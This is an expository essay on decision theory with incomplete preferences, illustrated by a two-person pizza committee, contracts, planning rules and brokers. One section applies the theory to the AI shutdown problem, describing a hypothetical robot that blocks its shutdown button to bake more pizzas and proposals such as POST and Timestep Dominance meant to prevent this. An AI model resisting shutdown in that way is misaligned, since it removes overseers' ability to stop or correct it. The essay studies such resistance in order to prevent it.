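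Preferences that aren't strongly incomplete can be represented by a utility function, even if they contain gaps. Suppose an agent has no preference between A and C, and none between C and B. It then can't prefer either of A and B to the other, because that would make its preferences strongly incomplete. We can therefore sort the options into groups, with no preference inside any group and a preference between any two options from different groups. All the preferences between two groups must point the same way, or transitivity would create a preference inside one of them. We get the utility function by giving better groups higher numbers.

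Together, these steps imply that only preferences of the second kind are stable. Until it acts like a utility maximizer, an agent with strongly incomplete preferences has a reason to sign a contract or change its own preferences. Stable preferences can still contain gaps. If only John gives up his veto, the committee ranks both pepperoni and anchovy above mushroom but has no preference between the two. On this menu, it acts like someone who thinks they are equally good and doesn't bother to swap them.

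The argument was partly a response to Thornley, who had proposed using preference gaps to build AI systems that humans can shut down. If such a system would fill in its gaps, the safeguard might not last. *What's Hard About The Shutdown Problem* (2023) restates the argument and clarifies that it applies to agents that keep what they have, not ones that choose at random. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023) denies that agents with gaps must follow dominated strategies. Thornley has also proposed a rule that lets an agent avoid the loss by planning its trades, without filling its gaps.

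### When the contract has nothing to offer

John and David's preferences are always strongly incomplete, but a contract doesn't always help them both. In the earlier example, they start the evening with cheese, and open offers of mushroom, anchovy and pepperoni each arrive once, in random order. Under the veto rule they eat pepperoni two thirds of the time and anchovy the rest, and each man averages about 2.33. If they exchange vetoes, they always finish with pepperoni, which raises John's average to 3 but lowers David's to 2.

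Randomizing the contract can't fix this. The committee never ends with mushroom under the veto rule, so a contract can't make pepperoni more likely by making mushroom less likely. Any contract that changes the odds must make pepperoni or anchovy less likely. A higher chance of pepperoni hurts David, a higher chance of anchovy hurts John, and adding a chance of mushroom would only make things worse.

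The recipe for keeping anchovy fixed still works, but it doesn't change the odds. If John always gives up his veto and David gives his up a third of the time, they eat pepperoni two thirds of the time and anchovy one third, just as they would without a contract. Wentworth and Lorell claim that an agent with strongly incomplete preferences can always shift some probability to a better option, but this requires that the agent sometimes ends up with the worse one.

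In their own example, with three random offers from all five toppings, it sometimes does. Under the veto rule, both men average 3.024. To keep the chance of anchovy fixed, John must give up his veto for certain and David must give up his with probability 7/9. The chance of mushroom then falls from 10.4% to 5.6%, the chance of pepperoni rises from 23.2% to 28%, and both men average 3.072, a gain of less than 0.05 points each. They still end up with mushroom on the 5.6% of evenings when nothing better is offered.

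A contract can also help when every pizza they might finish with is undominated. Suppose the three offers are pepperoni, anchovy and artichoke, and artichoke is worth 2.1 to David and 1.1 to John. David prefers artichoke to pepperoni and John prefers it to anchovy, so under the veto rule they keep it if it comes first. But a coin toss between pepperoni and anchovy is worth 2.5 to David and 2 to John, so both would gain by agreeing to swap artichoke for whichever of the other two comes next. This contract depends on how strong their preferences are, unlike the one that keeps anchovy fixed. If artichoke were worth 2.9 to both men, they would be right to keep it.

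So to tell whether an agent should fill its gaps, we need to know what the gaps are, which offers it expects, and in some cases how much its members care.

### Why they might not sign

John and David seem inconsistent. They judge each trade without looking ahead, yet they sign a contract only for the sake of future trades. *Why Not Subagents?* acknowledges this and replies that the foresight could come from outside the agent. A designer might choose a short-sighted agent's preferences in advance, or evolution might shape them. Alternatively, the members could look ahead while trading, but they would then have to commit to a plan for responding to new information instead of a fixed ranking of pizzas. The first reply shows that a designer might want to fill the gaps, but not that the agent would fill them itself.

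The exchange also fails if one of the promised trades can never happen. If anchovy sometimes follows mushroom but pepperoni never follows anchovy, David's promise does nothing for John. The committee can still add a preference for pepperoni over anchovy without harm, but it gains nothing by doing so. The argument then supports only the weaker conclusion that filling the gaps is harmless, which doesn't give an agent a reason to fill them.

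Irreversible steps can cause the same problem. Suppose the shop bakes each pizza as soon as they choose it and won't take it back. Once the anchovy pizza is in the oven, John can't get the pepperoni that made his promise worthwhile. They could avoid this by trading vouchers and having the shop bake only the pizza on the last voucher they hold. This works only if the irreversible step can wait until trading is over, because a step taken earlier makes the later trade impossible whatever they have promised.

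### Different beliefs

So far John and David have agreed about which offers are likely. Now suppose that, of the two kinds of evening, John expects mushroom and then anchovy with a probability of 90%, while David thinks both kinds are equally likely. John expects to give way often and get little in return, so he will sign only if David gives up his veto at least four and a half times as often as John does. David will sign only if he gives up his veto at most twice as often as John, so no pair of probabilities satisfies both conditions.

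*Why Not Subagents?* suggests that bets or insurance might save the deal. If a point is worth $2 to each man, David could pay John $3 whenever anchovy replaces mushroom, and John could pay David $3 whenever pepperoni replaces anchovy. The man who pays $3 gets a pizza worth $4 more to him, while the other receives $3 and gets a pizza worth $2 less to him. Each is $1 better off whichever switch happens, so their beliefs about which is more likely no longer matter.

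The payments also help when mushroom, anchovy and pepperoni each arrive once in random order. The committee always finishes with pepperoni, and in the two orders that begin with anchovy, John pays David $3 for it. Counting the money, both men average 2.5 points instead of 2.33. The earlier contracts couldn't help both men with these offers because those contracts included no way to share the gain.

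The members could also bet their influence. *A Shutdown Problem Proposal* describes an AI system with two members, one certain that humans will press a shutdown button and the other certain that they won't. In the comments, one participant calls betting all their influence on the button a "free move" for both members, since each gives up control only in a situation it thinks will never happen.

Whether such a bet helps John and David depends on their beliefs. If David is certain that the offers will be mushroom and then anchovy, and John is certain that they will be anchovy and then pepperoni, each takes full control of the evenings he expects. David chooses anchovy on his evenings and John chooses pepperoni on his, as if they had exchanged vetoes. If their beliefs are swapped, John chooses mushroom on his evenings and David chooses anchovy on his, which is what they would have eaten under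 the veto rule without the bet.

### The cost of a contract

In the example with three random offers, the contract gains each man 0.048 points, or about 10 cents at $2 a point. If a lawyer charges each of them a dollar for the contract, they should go without it.

*Why Not Subagents?* challenges economists who say that most real markets have no representative agent. It argues that if contracts could make the members of such a market better off, someone could arrange them and take a share of the gains. So either the market already acts like a single utility maximizer, or someone could profit by making it do so. Wentworth and Lorell expect most of the work to be designing contracts whose benefits ordinary people can see, and marketing them. But the argument leaves out the possibility that this work costs more than the gains are worth. A market could then have no representative agent and still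 offer nobody a profit from creating one.

Private information can also block an agreement. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that if a buyer and a seller each know only their own valuation, and the possible valuations overlap, no voluntary arrangement without an outside subsidy can guarantee a trade every time both could gain. John and David face this problem when they negotiate payments and neither knows how much the other cares. John has a reason to understate what pepperoni is worth to him, and David has a reason to exaggerate what he loses by giving up anchovy. They might fail to agree on a price even when a fair one exists.

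The theorem is less of a problem for the contract that keeps anchovy fixed. That contract doesn't use the strength of anyone's preferences, so neither man can improve his terms by lying about how much he cares. They still have to know each other's rankings and agree on how likely each offer is. They also give up any larger gains that require knowing how strongly each of them feels.

### The order of offers after signing

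If both promises apply and every offer is open, the order of the offers no longer matters. When a fixed menu includes pepperoni but not sausage, the committee ends up with pepperoni, as a single person with the same complete ranking would.

Under the randomized contract, the order of offers sometimes still matters. Suppose the draw leaves David with his veto, and mushroom, anchovy and pepperoni are each offered once. The committee will trade mushroom for either anchovy or pepperoni but won't trade those two for each other, so it ends up with whichever of them is offered first. Two committees with the same members, contract and offers can end up with different pizzas because they drew different numbers when they signed. An observer who didn't know about the draw would have to treat it as hidden state.

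With the payments, the order of the offers affects how much money each member ends up with instead of which pizza they eat. When the three offers arrive in random order, the committee always eats pepperoni, but John ends up $3 poorer if anchovy comes first. If the order is mushroom, anchovy, pepperoni, David pays John $3 at the second offer and gets it back at the third. Someone who looked only at the pizza would see no path dependence, just as someone who looked only at the price in Alice and Bob's market couldn't tell which of them was richer.

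When the offers are for specific swaps, a contract can even create an order effect. Suppose the committee holds mushroom and gets two offers, one to swap mushroom for anchovy and one to swap anchovy for pepperoni. Under the veto rule, it keeps mushroom whichever offer comes first. After an exchange of vetoes, it ends with pepperoni if the anchovy offer comes first. If the pepperoni offer comes first, that offer lapses because the committee has no anchovy to swap, and the committee ends with anchovy. Both men prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but John likes anchovy less than mushroom.

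Path dependence may also return when members have different beliefs. A theorem by the economist John Harsanyi gives conditions under which a group maximizes a weighted sum of its members' utilities. A commenter on *A Shutdown Problem Proposal* mentions a generalization in which members have different beliefs and their weights change over time, much as if they were betting their influence on their forecasts. If David's forecasts keep coming true, his tastes will count for more, so the group's later choices will depend on what happened earlier.

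### Choosing among contracts

*Why Not Subagents?* doesn't say which completion a group will choose when several would improve on the veto rule. It treats the choice as a bargaining problem and argues that the members will avoid a dominated outcome unless bargaining breaks down.

In the example with anchovy and then pepperoni on three evenings in four, John and David have to bargain over *q*, the probability that David gives up his veto. John always gives up his. Compared with the veto rule, David gains 0.5 − 0.75*q* and John gains 1.5*q* − 0.25, so both gain if *q* is between 1/6 and 2/3. David gets almost all the benefit near the bottom of this range, and John does near the top.

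Keeping anchovy fixed gives a *q* of 1/3, and each man then gains a quarter of a point. But they don't have to choose this value. If they maximized the sum of their utilities, they would choose 2/3, which leaves David with no gain. If we tripled David's utilities, the same method would give 1/6 and leave John with no gain. Tripling them doesn't change what David would choose in any situation, so the men can't use the sum to settle the contract unless they have some way to compare their utilities.

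Soares thinks members also need a shared idea of what is fair. One option he mentions is to give each person a utility halfway between the best and worst deals available. David's best deal gains him 0.375, John's gains him 0.75, and each man's worst deal gains him nothing. Choosing *q* = 5/12 gives each man half of his largest possible gain. Tripling David's numbers would triple both his best gain and his actual one, so the halfway point would stay at 5/12.

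They might not agree that this is fair, and each can still veto the contract. A commenter on *A Shutdown Problem Proposal* points out that when every member has a veto, any of them can threaten to block everything unless they get a certain share. David might say he won't sign a contract with a *q* above 1/4, while John says he won't sign one with a *q* below 1/2. If neither backs down, they go back to the veto rule and eat mushroom one evening in four, although both would rather have pepperoni.

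## An agent that plans its trades ahead

John and David hold mushroom and know that two specific offers are coming, mushroom for anchovy and then anchovy for pepperoni. Under the veto rule, John refuses the anchovy and they eat mushroom. Suppose they vote on whole plans instead of single trades. They have three to choose from:

| Plan | Dinner | David | John |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse the anchovy | Mushroom | 1 | 2 |
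| Take the anchovy and stop | Anchovy | 3 | 1 |
| Make both trades | Pepperoni | 2 | 3 |

Both men prefer pepperoni to mushroom, so they accept the anchovy. John doesn't mind holding an anchovy pizza for a few minutes if he isn't going to eat it.

Once they hold anchovy, though, David would rather stop, so John should agree to the plan only if David gives up his veto on the second trade. All the members must consent to the plan, but they then carry it out even if one of them dislikes a particular step.

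### Two rules for choosing a plan

Thornley answered Wentworth and Lorell in 2023 with the *Caprice Rule*, which he named after a rule of Brian Weatherson's for people with several probability functions. You rule out a plan if another available plan has a result that every member ranks at least as high and at least one member ranks higher. You then choose freely among the plans that remain. In symbols, let *P* be the set of available plans, *r(p)* the result of plan *p*, and *uᵢ* the utility function of member *i*. The rule permits *p* if and only if no *q* in *P* satisfies both of these:

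- uᵢ(r(q)) ≥ uᵢ(r(p)) for every member i
- uᵢ(r(q)) > uᵢ(r(p)) for at least one member i

In the table, the Caprice Rule rules out keeping mushroom, even though the veto rule requires it. The Caprice Rule permits pepperoni but also stopping at anchovy, which leaves John worse off than at the start. It compares plans only with each other and gives no special protection to what the committee already has. Members who want that protection can also require that nobody like the plan's result less than what they hold now. Only pepperoni passes both tests.

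Under the Caprice Rule, Nora, the lawyer who might teach music, never settles for a job she likes less than one she has turned down or one she knows she could still get. So in the souring tree she ends with A or B but never A-, and in the sweetening tree she ends with B or A+ but never A.

*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (Petersen, 2023) proposes a similar rule called *Dynamic Strong Maximality*. It builds on *strong maximality*, Richard Bradley's rule for a single choice. Strong maximality removes every option to which the agent prefers another, then removes any option the agent considers exactly as good as a removed one, and repeats this until no more can be removed. Suppose Clara prefers pepperoni to mushroom, is indifferent between mushroom and olives, and has never compared olives with pepperoni. She prefers neither of the other options to olives, but strong maximality removes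 olives because she considers them exactly as good as mushroom, which has been removed. John and David don't need this extra step because their preferences are transitive. If they were indifferent between mushroom and olives, they would also prefer pepperoni to olives.

Petersen's rule applies this test to plans and adds a tie-breaker that looks back to the start. Let *S(n)* be the plans that pass strong maximality among those still available at point *n*, and let 0 be the start. We can write the rule as two conditions on following plan *p* at point *n*:

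- (a) p is in S(n).
- (b) No q in S(n) was in S(0) unless p was in S(0) too.

Suppose Nora has swapped A for B and is now offered A-. Both B and A- pass condition (a), since she has no preference between them. But at the start A ruled out A-, while nothing ruled out B, so condition (b) requires her to keep B. This condition never requires her to take a job she likes less than another she could still have. When preferences are transitive and the agent knows what is coming, this rule and the Caprice Rule permit the same final states.

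### What planning guarantees

Petersen calls an agent *unexploitable* if its preferences never compel a series of trades that leaves it with a sure loss. An agent is *opportunistic* if it also avoids sure losses that its preferences merely permit, and never passes up a sure gain. The veto rule makes John and David unexploitable, but it doesn't make them opportunistic.

Even an agent without foresight is unexploitable if its preferences are Suzumura consistent and it knows what each trade will give it. In a pump that compels every step, the agent prefers what it gets in each trade to what it gives up, yet prefers what it had at the start to what it has at the end. Those preferences form a loop, which Suzumura consistency forbids.

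To be opportunistic, it has to look ahead. Petersen proves that agents who follow Dynamic Strong Maximality never end up with a plan to which they preferred another available one. The proofs assume that the agent's preferences are Suzumura consistent and stay the same throughout, and that it knows which choices might arise and how likely each chance event is. The remaining assumptions depend on how it plans:

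| Way of planning | Where the guarantee holds |
|---|---|
| Choose the best plan afresh at every step | Under certainty, and under uncertainty if the chance of an event doesn't depend on what the agent plans to do after it |
| Work backwards from the last choice | Under certainty and uncertainty, even if those chances do depend on the agent's plans |
| Choose a plan at the start and stick to it | Under certainty and uncertainty, because the agent never abandons its original choice |

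The chances would depend on the agent's plans if, for example, a shop offered pepperoni only to customers it expected to refuse anchovy afterwards.

Working backwards can fail if the agent uses ordinary strong maximality without the tie-breaker. Suppose Clara can take pepperoni now, or come back later and choose between mushroom and olives. She is indifferent between those two, so later she might take the olives. She has no preference between olives and pepperoni, so she might wait. But if she had compared all three pizzas at once, she would have ruled out the olives.

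The tie-breaker also protects Nora from Gustafsson's four offers, in which she took a pay cut to avoid a worse choice later. At the fourth offer she can keep A or teach for $59,000. She keeps A, because she ruled out the $59,000 job at the start, when she could have taught for $60,000. She can therefore refuse the earlier pay cuts safely. But this reasoning relies on a job that is no longer available to her, which Gustafsson's Decision-Tree Separability doesn't allow, so anyone who accepts his principle has to reject Petersen's tie-breaker.

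Thornley thinks an agent with gaps in its preferences gives up less by sticking to a plan than an agent with circular preferences does. The circular trader has to refuse a trade she would prefer to make, while Nora only uses her plan to choose between jobs she can't rank. Similarly, the pizza committee doesn't act against its shared preferences when it swaps anchovy for pepperoni, although David acts against his own.

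### When the order of offers stops mattering

Suppose John and David start with cheese and know that open offers of mushroom, anchovy and pepperoni will each arrive once. They can get any one of these pizzas by accepting its offer and refusing the other two, so the order of the offers doesn't affect which pizzas they can get. Pepperoni and anchovy are undominated, and the Caprice Rule lets John and David choose either one.

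If they toss a fair coin, each pizza has an even chance whatever the order. David then averages 2.5 and John 2, instead of about 2.33 each under the veto rule, because the mushroom offer no longer helps John.

Two identical committees with identical offers can still end up with different pizzas, because their coins may land differently. The outcome now depends on an arbitrary choice between plans instead of the order of the offers. The Caprice Rule also permits the committee to choose whichever undominated pizza is offered first. That would bring the order effect back, and the committee would end up with anchovy in the three orders where it comes before pepperoni.

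With specific offers, planning can't remove the order effect completely, because the order determines which plans are possible. If the committee holds mushroom and the offer to trade anchovy for pepperoni comes first, no plan leads to pepperoni.

When every offer is open but comes as a surprise, the committee can compare each new pizza only with the one it holds. If it keeps what it has whenever it can't rank the two, it makes the same trades as under the veto rule, and the order of the offers again determines what it eats.

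Surprises can also make an agent miss something better. A committee that holds mushroom might refuse anchovy and learn only later that it could have traded the anchovy for pepperoni. Petersen attributes such losses to the agent's ignorance rather than its gaps. John would make the same mistake if he traded alone, since his complete ranking puts anchovy below mushroom.

### Offers that might not come

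Most agents are somewhere between these two cases. They know an offer might come but not whether it will. Wentworth raised this uncertainty as his main objection to the Caprice Rule. When someone offers John and David anchovy for their mushroom, they don't know whether anyone will offer pepperoni for the anchovy. Wentworth also suspects that small decision trees make planning look easier than it is, because they give every trade outside the tree a probability of zero.

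Thornley replies that the committee can treat accepting the anchovy as a lottery. Let *c* be the probability that the pepperoni offer comes, and let *p* be the probability that the committee would then accept it. Taking the anchovy leads to pepperoni with probability *cp* and to anchovy with probability 1 − *cp*. If John and David have agreed to accept the pepperoni, *p* is 1, so David averages 3 − *c* and John averages 1 + 2*c*.

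Keeping the mushroom gives David 1 and John 2. David therefore prefers the lottery for any value of *c*, and John prefers it when *c* is above one half. At one half, John is indifferent and David still gains, so the committee prefers the lottery. Below one half, John prefers the mushroom, so the committee has a preferential gap between the two options and the Caprice Rule permits either. In a larger tree, the agent predicts what it would do at each later choice and uses those predictions to evaluate each earlier choice.

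Another participant in the discussion thought this still let the committee choose badly. Suppose *c* is 10% and they refuse the trade and keep the mushroom. If the pepperoni offer comes, they have mushroom, which they like less than the pepperoni they could have had. If it doesn't come, they have mushroom instead of anchovy, and they have no preference between those. The participant argued that refusing is therefore a dominated strategy, because it sometimes gives them a worse result than accepting and never a better one.

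Under Thornley's stricter definition, one lottery dominates another only if its result is at least as good in every case and better in some case. He calls the looser relation *pseudodominance*. Refusing is pseudodominated here but not dominated, because anchovy isn't at least as good as mushroom for the committee. John has a good reason to refuse, since accepting would lower his average from 2 to 1.2.

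Thornley also shows that always preferring the pseudodominating option leads to circular preferences. Let B+ be Nora's teaching job at $61,000 and B- the same job at $59,000, and let a coin settle each gamble:

1. B pseudodominates "B- on heads, A+ on tails". It is better on heads, and she has no preference on tails.
2. "B- on heads, A+ on tails" pseudodominates A. It is better on tails, and she has no preference on heads.
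3. A pseudodominates "A- on heads, B+ on tails", because it is better on heads.
4. "A- on heads, B+ on tails" pseudodominates B, because it is better on tails.

This is a strong reason not to require agents to avoid every pseudodominated choice. But it doesn't follow that an agent should compare gambles only case by case. Suppose a coin flip determines which of two envelopes holds Nora's law contract and which holds her teaching contract. Someone then adds a $1,000 raise to the contract in the left envelope. Whichever way the coin landed, she has no preference between the two contracts. Yet the left envelope gives her an even chance of A+ or B+, and the right one gives her an even chance of A or B.

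*Statewise Maximality* allows her to take the right envelope, because it is guaranteed not to contain a contract she likes less than the one in the left. *Stochastic Dominance* requires her to prefer the left, because it offers better jobs with the same chances. In *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, Francis and Gustafsson defend Stochastic Dominance in such cases by appealing to transitivity, the sure-thing principle, and the claim that reasoning about chances is appropriate at least when a choice involves no gaps. A committee that compares each member's average utility will agree with them, because every member who likes a higher salary has a higher average utility with the left envelope.

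A committee whose members judge gambles by their averages can also prefer a gamble to an option without preferring any of the gamble's possible results to that option. In the earlier example, both men preferred a coin toss between pepperoni and anchovy to an artichoke pizza, although the committee preferred neither pizza to artichoke. This violates *Negative Dominance*, the principle that you should prefer one gamble to another only if you prefer some possible result of the first to some possible result of the second. *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* shows that for some kinds of gaps, this principle conflicts with *Independence*, which says that mixing two gambles with the same third gamble shouldn't change your preference between them. Using averages satisfies Independence, so John and David have to give up Negative Dominance. Which plans count as undominated when chance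 is involved therefore depends on which of these principles you keep.

### Do the gaps close over time?

Suppose John and David hold pepperoni and swap it for anchovy, as the Caprice Rule permits. Someone then unexpectedly offers them mushroom. They have no preference between anchovy and mushroom, but if they accept, they will have traded pepperoni for something they both like less. To avoid this, they have to refuse the mushroom, as they would if they preferred anchovy.

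*Trammelling* is the worry that an agent's past choices will gradually make it behave as if it had a complete ranking. An agent that avoids losses might close the gaps in its ranking one by one, until none of them affects what it does.

Petersen argues that this can't happen if the agent knows what choices it may face, including the chances involved. It chooses a plan for every contingency at the start, so later events only carry out a choice it has already made. This part of the case is a conceptual argument, but for agents that meet unforeseen choices, Petersen proves several limits, assuming that no chance events are involved:

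- If the new choices lead only to options that the agent already knew it could reach, none of its gaps close.
- If new options appear, a gap may close, as in the pizza example. But the agent can still choose freely among options that it can't rank against each other, as long as it prefers nothing it has encountered to any of them.
- If the options fall into separate groups, with every pair ranked inside a group and no pair ranked across groups, at least one option from each group stays open. The agent can always choose freely among these.

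Nora's options don't form separate groups, because an extra $10,000 a year is enough to settle her choice between careers. She can rank law at $70,000 against teaching at $60,000, and teaching at $60,000 against teaching at $70,000, but not law at $70,000 against teaching at $70,000. Her options would form separate groups if she could compare salaries within law, within teaching and within nursing, but no difference in pay could settle a choice between careers. She could then still choose freely among the best-paid offer in each career, however many offers she got. John and David's pizzas don't form separate groups either, because both men rank sausage above everything else.

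Wentworth objected that Petersen's rule just moves the completion to the start. The agent picks one of several permitted plans and from then on behaves as if it had a complete ranking that favours that plan. We may not know in advance which ranking it will be, but Wentworth doesn't see why that matters. If an agent's gaps closed gradually in an unpredictable direction, we would still say that they had closed.

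Petersen answers that an agent can choose an option without being required to choose it. If Nora is offered A, A+ and B today and again tomorrow, she may take B the first time and A+ the second. If taking B had shown that she preferred it to A+, she couldn't then take A+. The small-improvement test also rules out indifference. B and A+ are both permitted each time she faces the choice.

Petersen is right about behavior over many evenings, since a committee that tosses a new coin each time won't follow one complete ranking. But someone who watches a single evening won't see this. Wentworth's objection is about an agent that makes one arbitrary choice and then protects it. The freedom the agent had before that choice doesn't help anyone who needs to change its plan later.

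An agent that could edit its own preferences might not keep the gaps in them. Thornley acknowledges that an agent with no preference between A and B may not mind acquiring one, because the new preference wouldn't lead it to choose anything it now likes less. Planning ahead removes the agent's main reason to fill the gaps without giving it a reason to keep them.

### Why the gaps matter for shutting down an AI

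Thornley came to this topic through the problem of building AI systems that people can switch off. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) sets out one of his theorems, which makes six assumptions about an agent with a shutdown button. Three of them are that the agent has transitive preferences, reasons backwards from later choices, and cares about what results from pressing the button but not about whether someone has tampered with the button. An agent that meets all six assumptions will prevent its own shutdown if it prefers what happens when it keeps running, and will cause it if it prefers what happens when it stops.

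In *The Shutdown Problem* (2024), Thornley therefore proposes training AI systems to have no preference between any two futures in which they are shut down after different lengths of time. The systems would still have preferences between futures of the same length, so they could do useful work. If those preferences are complete within each length, the futures form the separate groups that Petersen's last result requires.

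Wentworth's objection shows that a gap alone isn't enough, because an agent might arbitrarily choose a plan in which it keeps running, then stop anyone from interfering with it. Petersen agrees that the proposal needs more than gaps. Thornley adds *Timestep Dominance*, which makes the agent prefer one gamble to another if the first does better for some shutdown time and at least as well for every other.

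Suppose a robot will bake 5 pizzas if it is shut down after one hour and 10 if it is shut down after two. If it blocks its shutdown button, it will bake one fewer pizza in either case, but the chance of a two-hour run will rise from 10% to 90%. A robot that maximized the average number of pizzas would block the button, because that raises the average from 5.5 to 8.5. A robot that followed Timestep Dominance would leave the button alone, because it would then bake more pizzas for each possible shutdown time.

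Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, generalizes this. POST stands for "Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories", where a trajectory is a possible future. Thornley proves that POST, together with other conditions, makes an agent maximize expected utility while ignoring how likely each length is. The robot would then have no reason to give anything up for a longer run. Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, propose training such agents with a reward that shrinks when the agent keeps choosing runs of the same length. This encourages the agent to vary the length while still doing well at its task.

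By May 2026, critics of the older argument were also questioning whether safety requires gaps in a system's preferences. According to that argument, useful AI systems must avoid exploitation, so they must maximize a utility function, which will make them seize resources and resist control. But a utility function can rank actions as well as states of the world. A trading system could have a complete ranking that puts making no trade above any illegal trade, however profitable. A system's goals can also be narrow. A chess program that considers only legal moves can play extremely well without trying to hack its opponent's computer. On this view, the difficult questions are whether developers can train such limits into a powerful system, whether the limits will last as it improves, and whether companies will accept the cost.

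## A broker who decides the order of offers

John and David can only plan around offers they know are coming, and someone else may control those offers. Suppose a broker runs a pizza exchange with mushroom, anchovy and pepperoni in stock, and the two men start with cheese and follow the veto rule. They end up eating pepperoni if the broker offers it first, or anchovy if he offers that first. Offering anchovy first instead of pepperoni gives David 1 more point and John 2 fewer, although both still prefer their dinner to cheese.

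### Four powers

A broker may be able to choose the order of the offers, withhold some of them, bundle several together, or stop the trading early.

If the broker can only choose the order, he has to make all three offers, so the men end up with pepperoni or anchovy. If he can also withhold offers, he can leave them with mushroom by offering only that, or with cheese by offering nothing.

Stopping early gives the broker less control than withholding offers. Suppose a printed menu fixes the order as mushroom, anchovy, pepperoni, and the broker can only stop early. He can leave the men with cheese, mushroom or pepperoni, but not anchovy, because they already have mushroom when anchovy is offered, and John vetoes the switch.

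The broker can get past a veto by bundling swaps. If the men hold mushroom, John refuses to swap it for anchovy, even when a swap of anchovy for pepperoni comes next. If the broker offers the two swaps as one package, both men accept. The broker can also bundle a pizza with a payment. David won't give up anchovy for pepperoni, but if a point is worth $2 to each man, he will agree if John pays him $3.

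A complete ranking protects an agent only against the broker's choice of order, and only when the set of open offers is fixed. Trading alone, John finishes with pepperoni if all three offers arrive, whatever their order. But if the broker withholds pepperoni, John finishes with mushroom, and if anchovy is the only offer, he takes anchovy, since he prefers it to cheese. So if a shop gets a customer to buy something by hiding a better product, we can't conclude that the customer's preferences have gaps.

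### What the broker can't do

Under the veto rule, no member is ever worse off than at the start. If offers are open and the broker can withhold them, he can keep the committee at its starting option or move it to any option it prefers to that one, but to no others.

He can do this with a single offer, because the committee prefers the result of any series of accepted trades to its starting option. Extra steps only reduce his choices. Once the men have mushroom, for example, he can no longer get them to take anchovy.

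Within these limits, the broker can still decide who gets the gains from trade. The limits also protect members only from ending up worse off than they started, which doesn't help much if they start with something they hate.

### Selling the order

John would pay up to $4 to have pepperoni offered before anchovy, and David would pay up to $2 for the reverse. If the broker auctions the first place in the order, David drops out at $2 and John wins for about that price. David can't veto the payment, because John makes it privately with his own money.

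Both men are still better off than they were with cheese. But if the broker would have offered pepperoni first anyway, John paid $2 for nothing, and the committee ended up with something it likes less than what it could have had.

Their earlier contract with payments makes this worse, because John then pays David $3 if anchovy comes first. The order is now worth $3 to each of them, so they will bid the price up to about $3 instead of $2. They can fix this by making the payment independent of the order. If both give up their vetoes and John pays David $1 every evening, each man gets $5 of value, compared with an average of about $4.67 under the veto rule when all six orders are equally likely. The order then no longer affects either man, so the broker has nothing to sell them.

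The broker could also take money from somebody else. If the anchovy supplier pays him a commission, he can offer anchovy first every evening without charging John or David anything.

If the broker is the only seller, he can keep most of the gains. Sausage is worth $8 more than cheese to each man, so he can withhold everything else and charge each of them $7.99 for it. Selling them a series of improvements would earn him less if he has to charge both men the same fee. He could charge each man about $2 for mushroom, $2 for pepperoni and $2 for sausage, or $6 in all. Going through anchovy would earn him only about $4 from each, because John gains little from the first trade and David gains little from the second. The dealer who traded with the circular trader, however, earned more with every extra trade.

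A broker who stands between Alice and Bob can do the same with vegetables. In their first barter, each would have accepted slightly more than 4 peppers and 4 mushrooms for everything they started with. The broker can collect all 20 vegetables, hand back just over 16, and keep almost 2 peppers and almost 2 mushrooms. This works only if Alice and Bob can't trade directly.

### Refusing an early offer

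So far the men have taken any offer that improves on what they hold. Suppose instead that each looks ahead and uses his veto to get the dinner he wants. If they know the offers will be anchovy and then pepperoni, John should refuse the anchovy. They will still have cheese when the pepperoni is offered, and David will accept the trade. If the order is reversed, David should refuse the pepperoni and wait for anchovy.

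We can work backwards through all six orders of the three offers, assuming that both men know the order and each other's tastes:

| Order of offers | Dinner under the veto rule | Dinner if each man looks ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Mushroom, anchovy, pepperoni | Pepperoni | Pepperoni |
| Mushroom, pepperoni, anchovy | Pepperoni | Anchovy |
| Pepperoni, mushroom, anchovy | Pepperoni | Anchovy |
| Pepperoni, anchovy, mushroom | Pepperoni | Pepperoni |
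| Anchovy, mushroom, pepperoni | Anchovy | Pepperoni |
| Anchovy, pepperoni, mushroom | Anchovy | Pepperoni |

When John and David look ahead, they eat anchovy only when it comes last, instead of only when it comes first. David can then refuse everything before it, knowing that John will accept anchovy rather than end up with cheese. He can't do this when mushroom comes last, because if he refuses pepperoni, John will refuse anchovy to get mushroom, which David likes less than pepperoni.

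A broker who wants to sell anchovy can still do so by moving the anchovy offer from the start to the end. Individual foresight therefore doesn't stop the broker from steering the committee. To prevent this, the members would have to plan as a group and all commit to the plan.

Waiting is risky when the men don't know which offers are coming. John should refuse anchovy if he thinks the chance of a later pepperoni offer is above one third, because he would give up 1 point for a chance at 3. David should refuse pepperoni only if he thinks the chance of a later anchovy offer is above two thirds. If either man refuses and the offer he is waiting for never comes, they both eat cheese, which both like least. The broker can therefore threaten them by announcing that the current offer is the last.

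A member can also hold out for money. David might refuse even sausage unless John pays him. *The Disunity of Unanimity* (2003) argues that when members can pay each other but bargaining is costly, a unanimity rule may block a proposal that every member favours in principle. If bargaining cost nothing, the members would reach the same result under any voting rule.

### Neighbours who swap

The broker in the pizza exchange decides which pizza a group will share. He can have similar power over people who each own something and trade only with their neighbours. Suppose three people live in a row and own objects *a*, *b* and *c*. Two neighbours swap only if both gain.

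| Person | Starts with | Ranking, best first | Ends with if 1 and 2 swap first | Ends with if 2 and 3 swap first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | *a* | *b*, *a*, *c* | *b* | *a* |
| 2 | *b* | *a*, *c*, *b* | *a* | *c* |
| 3 | *c* | *b*, *c*, *a* | *c* | *b* |

If persons 1 and 2 swap first, both get their favourites and refuse any further trade, so person 3 can't get *b*, which they wanted. If persons 2 and 3 swap first, person 3 gets *b*, and person 1 is stuck because person 2 now has only *c* to offer, which person 1 likes least. Whoever introduces the neighbours therefore decides whether person 1 or person 3 gets *b*.

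Person 2 could prevent this by looking ahead. He prefers *a* to *c*, so if person 3 approaches him first, he should refuse and wait for person 1. But he has to know that person 1 is interested, and a broker may have a reason not to tell him.

Gourvès, Lesca and Wilczynski (2017), in *Object Allocation via Swaps along a Social Network*, studied such swaps in networks of any shape. Each person owns one object, ranks all the objects without ties, and can swap only with people she is linked to. There are no payments. The swapping always stops, but it can end in a bad allocation.

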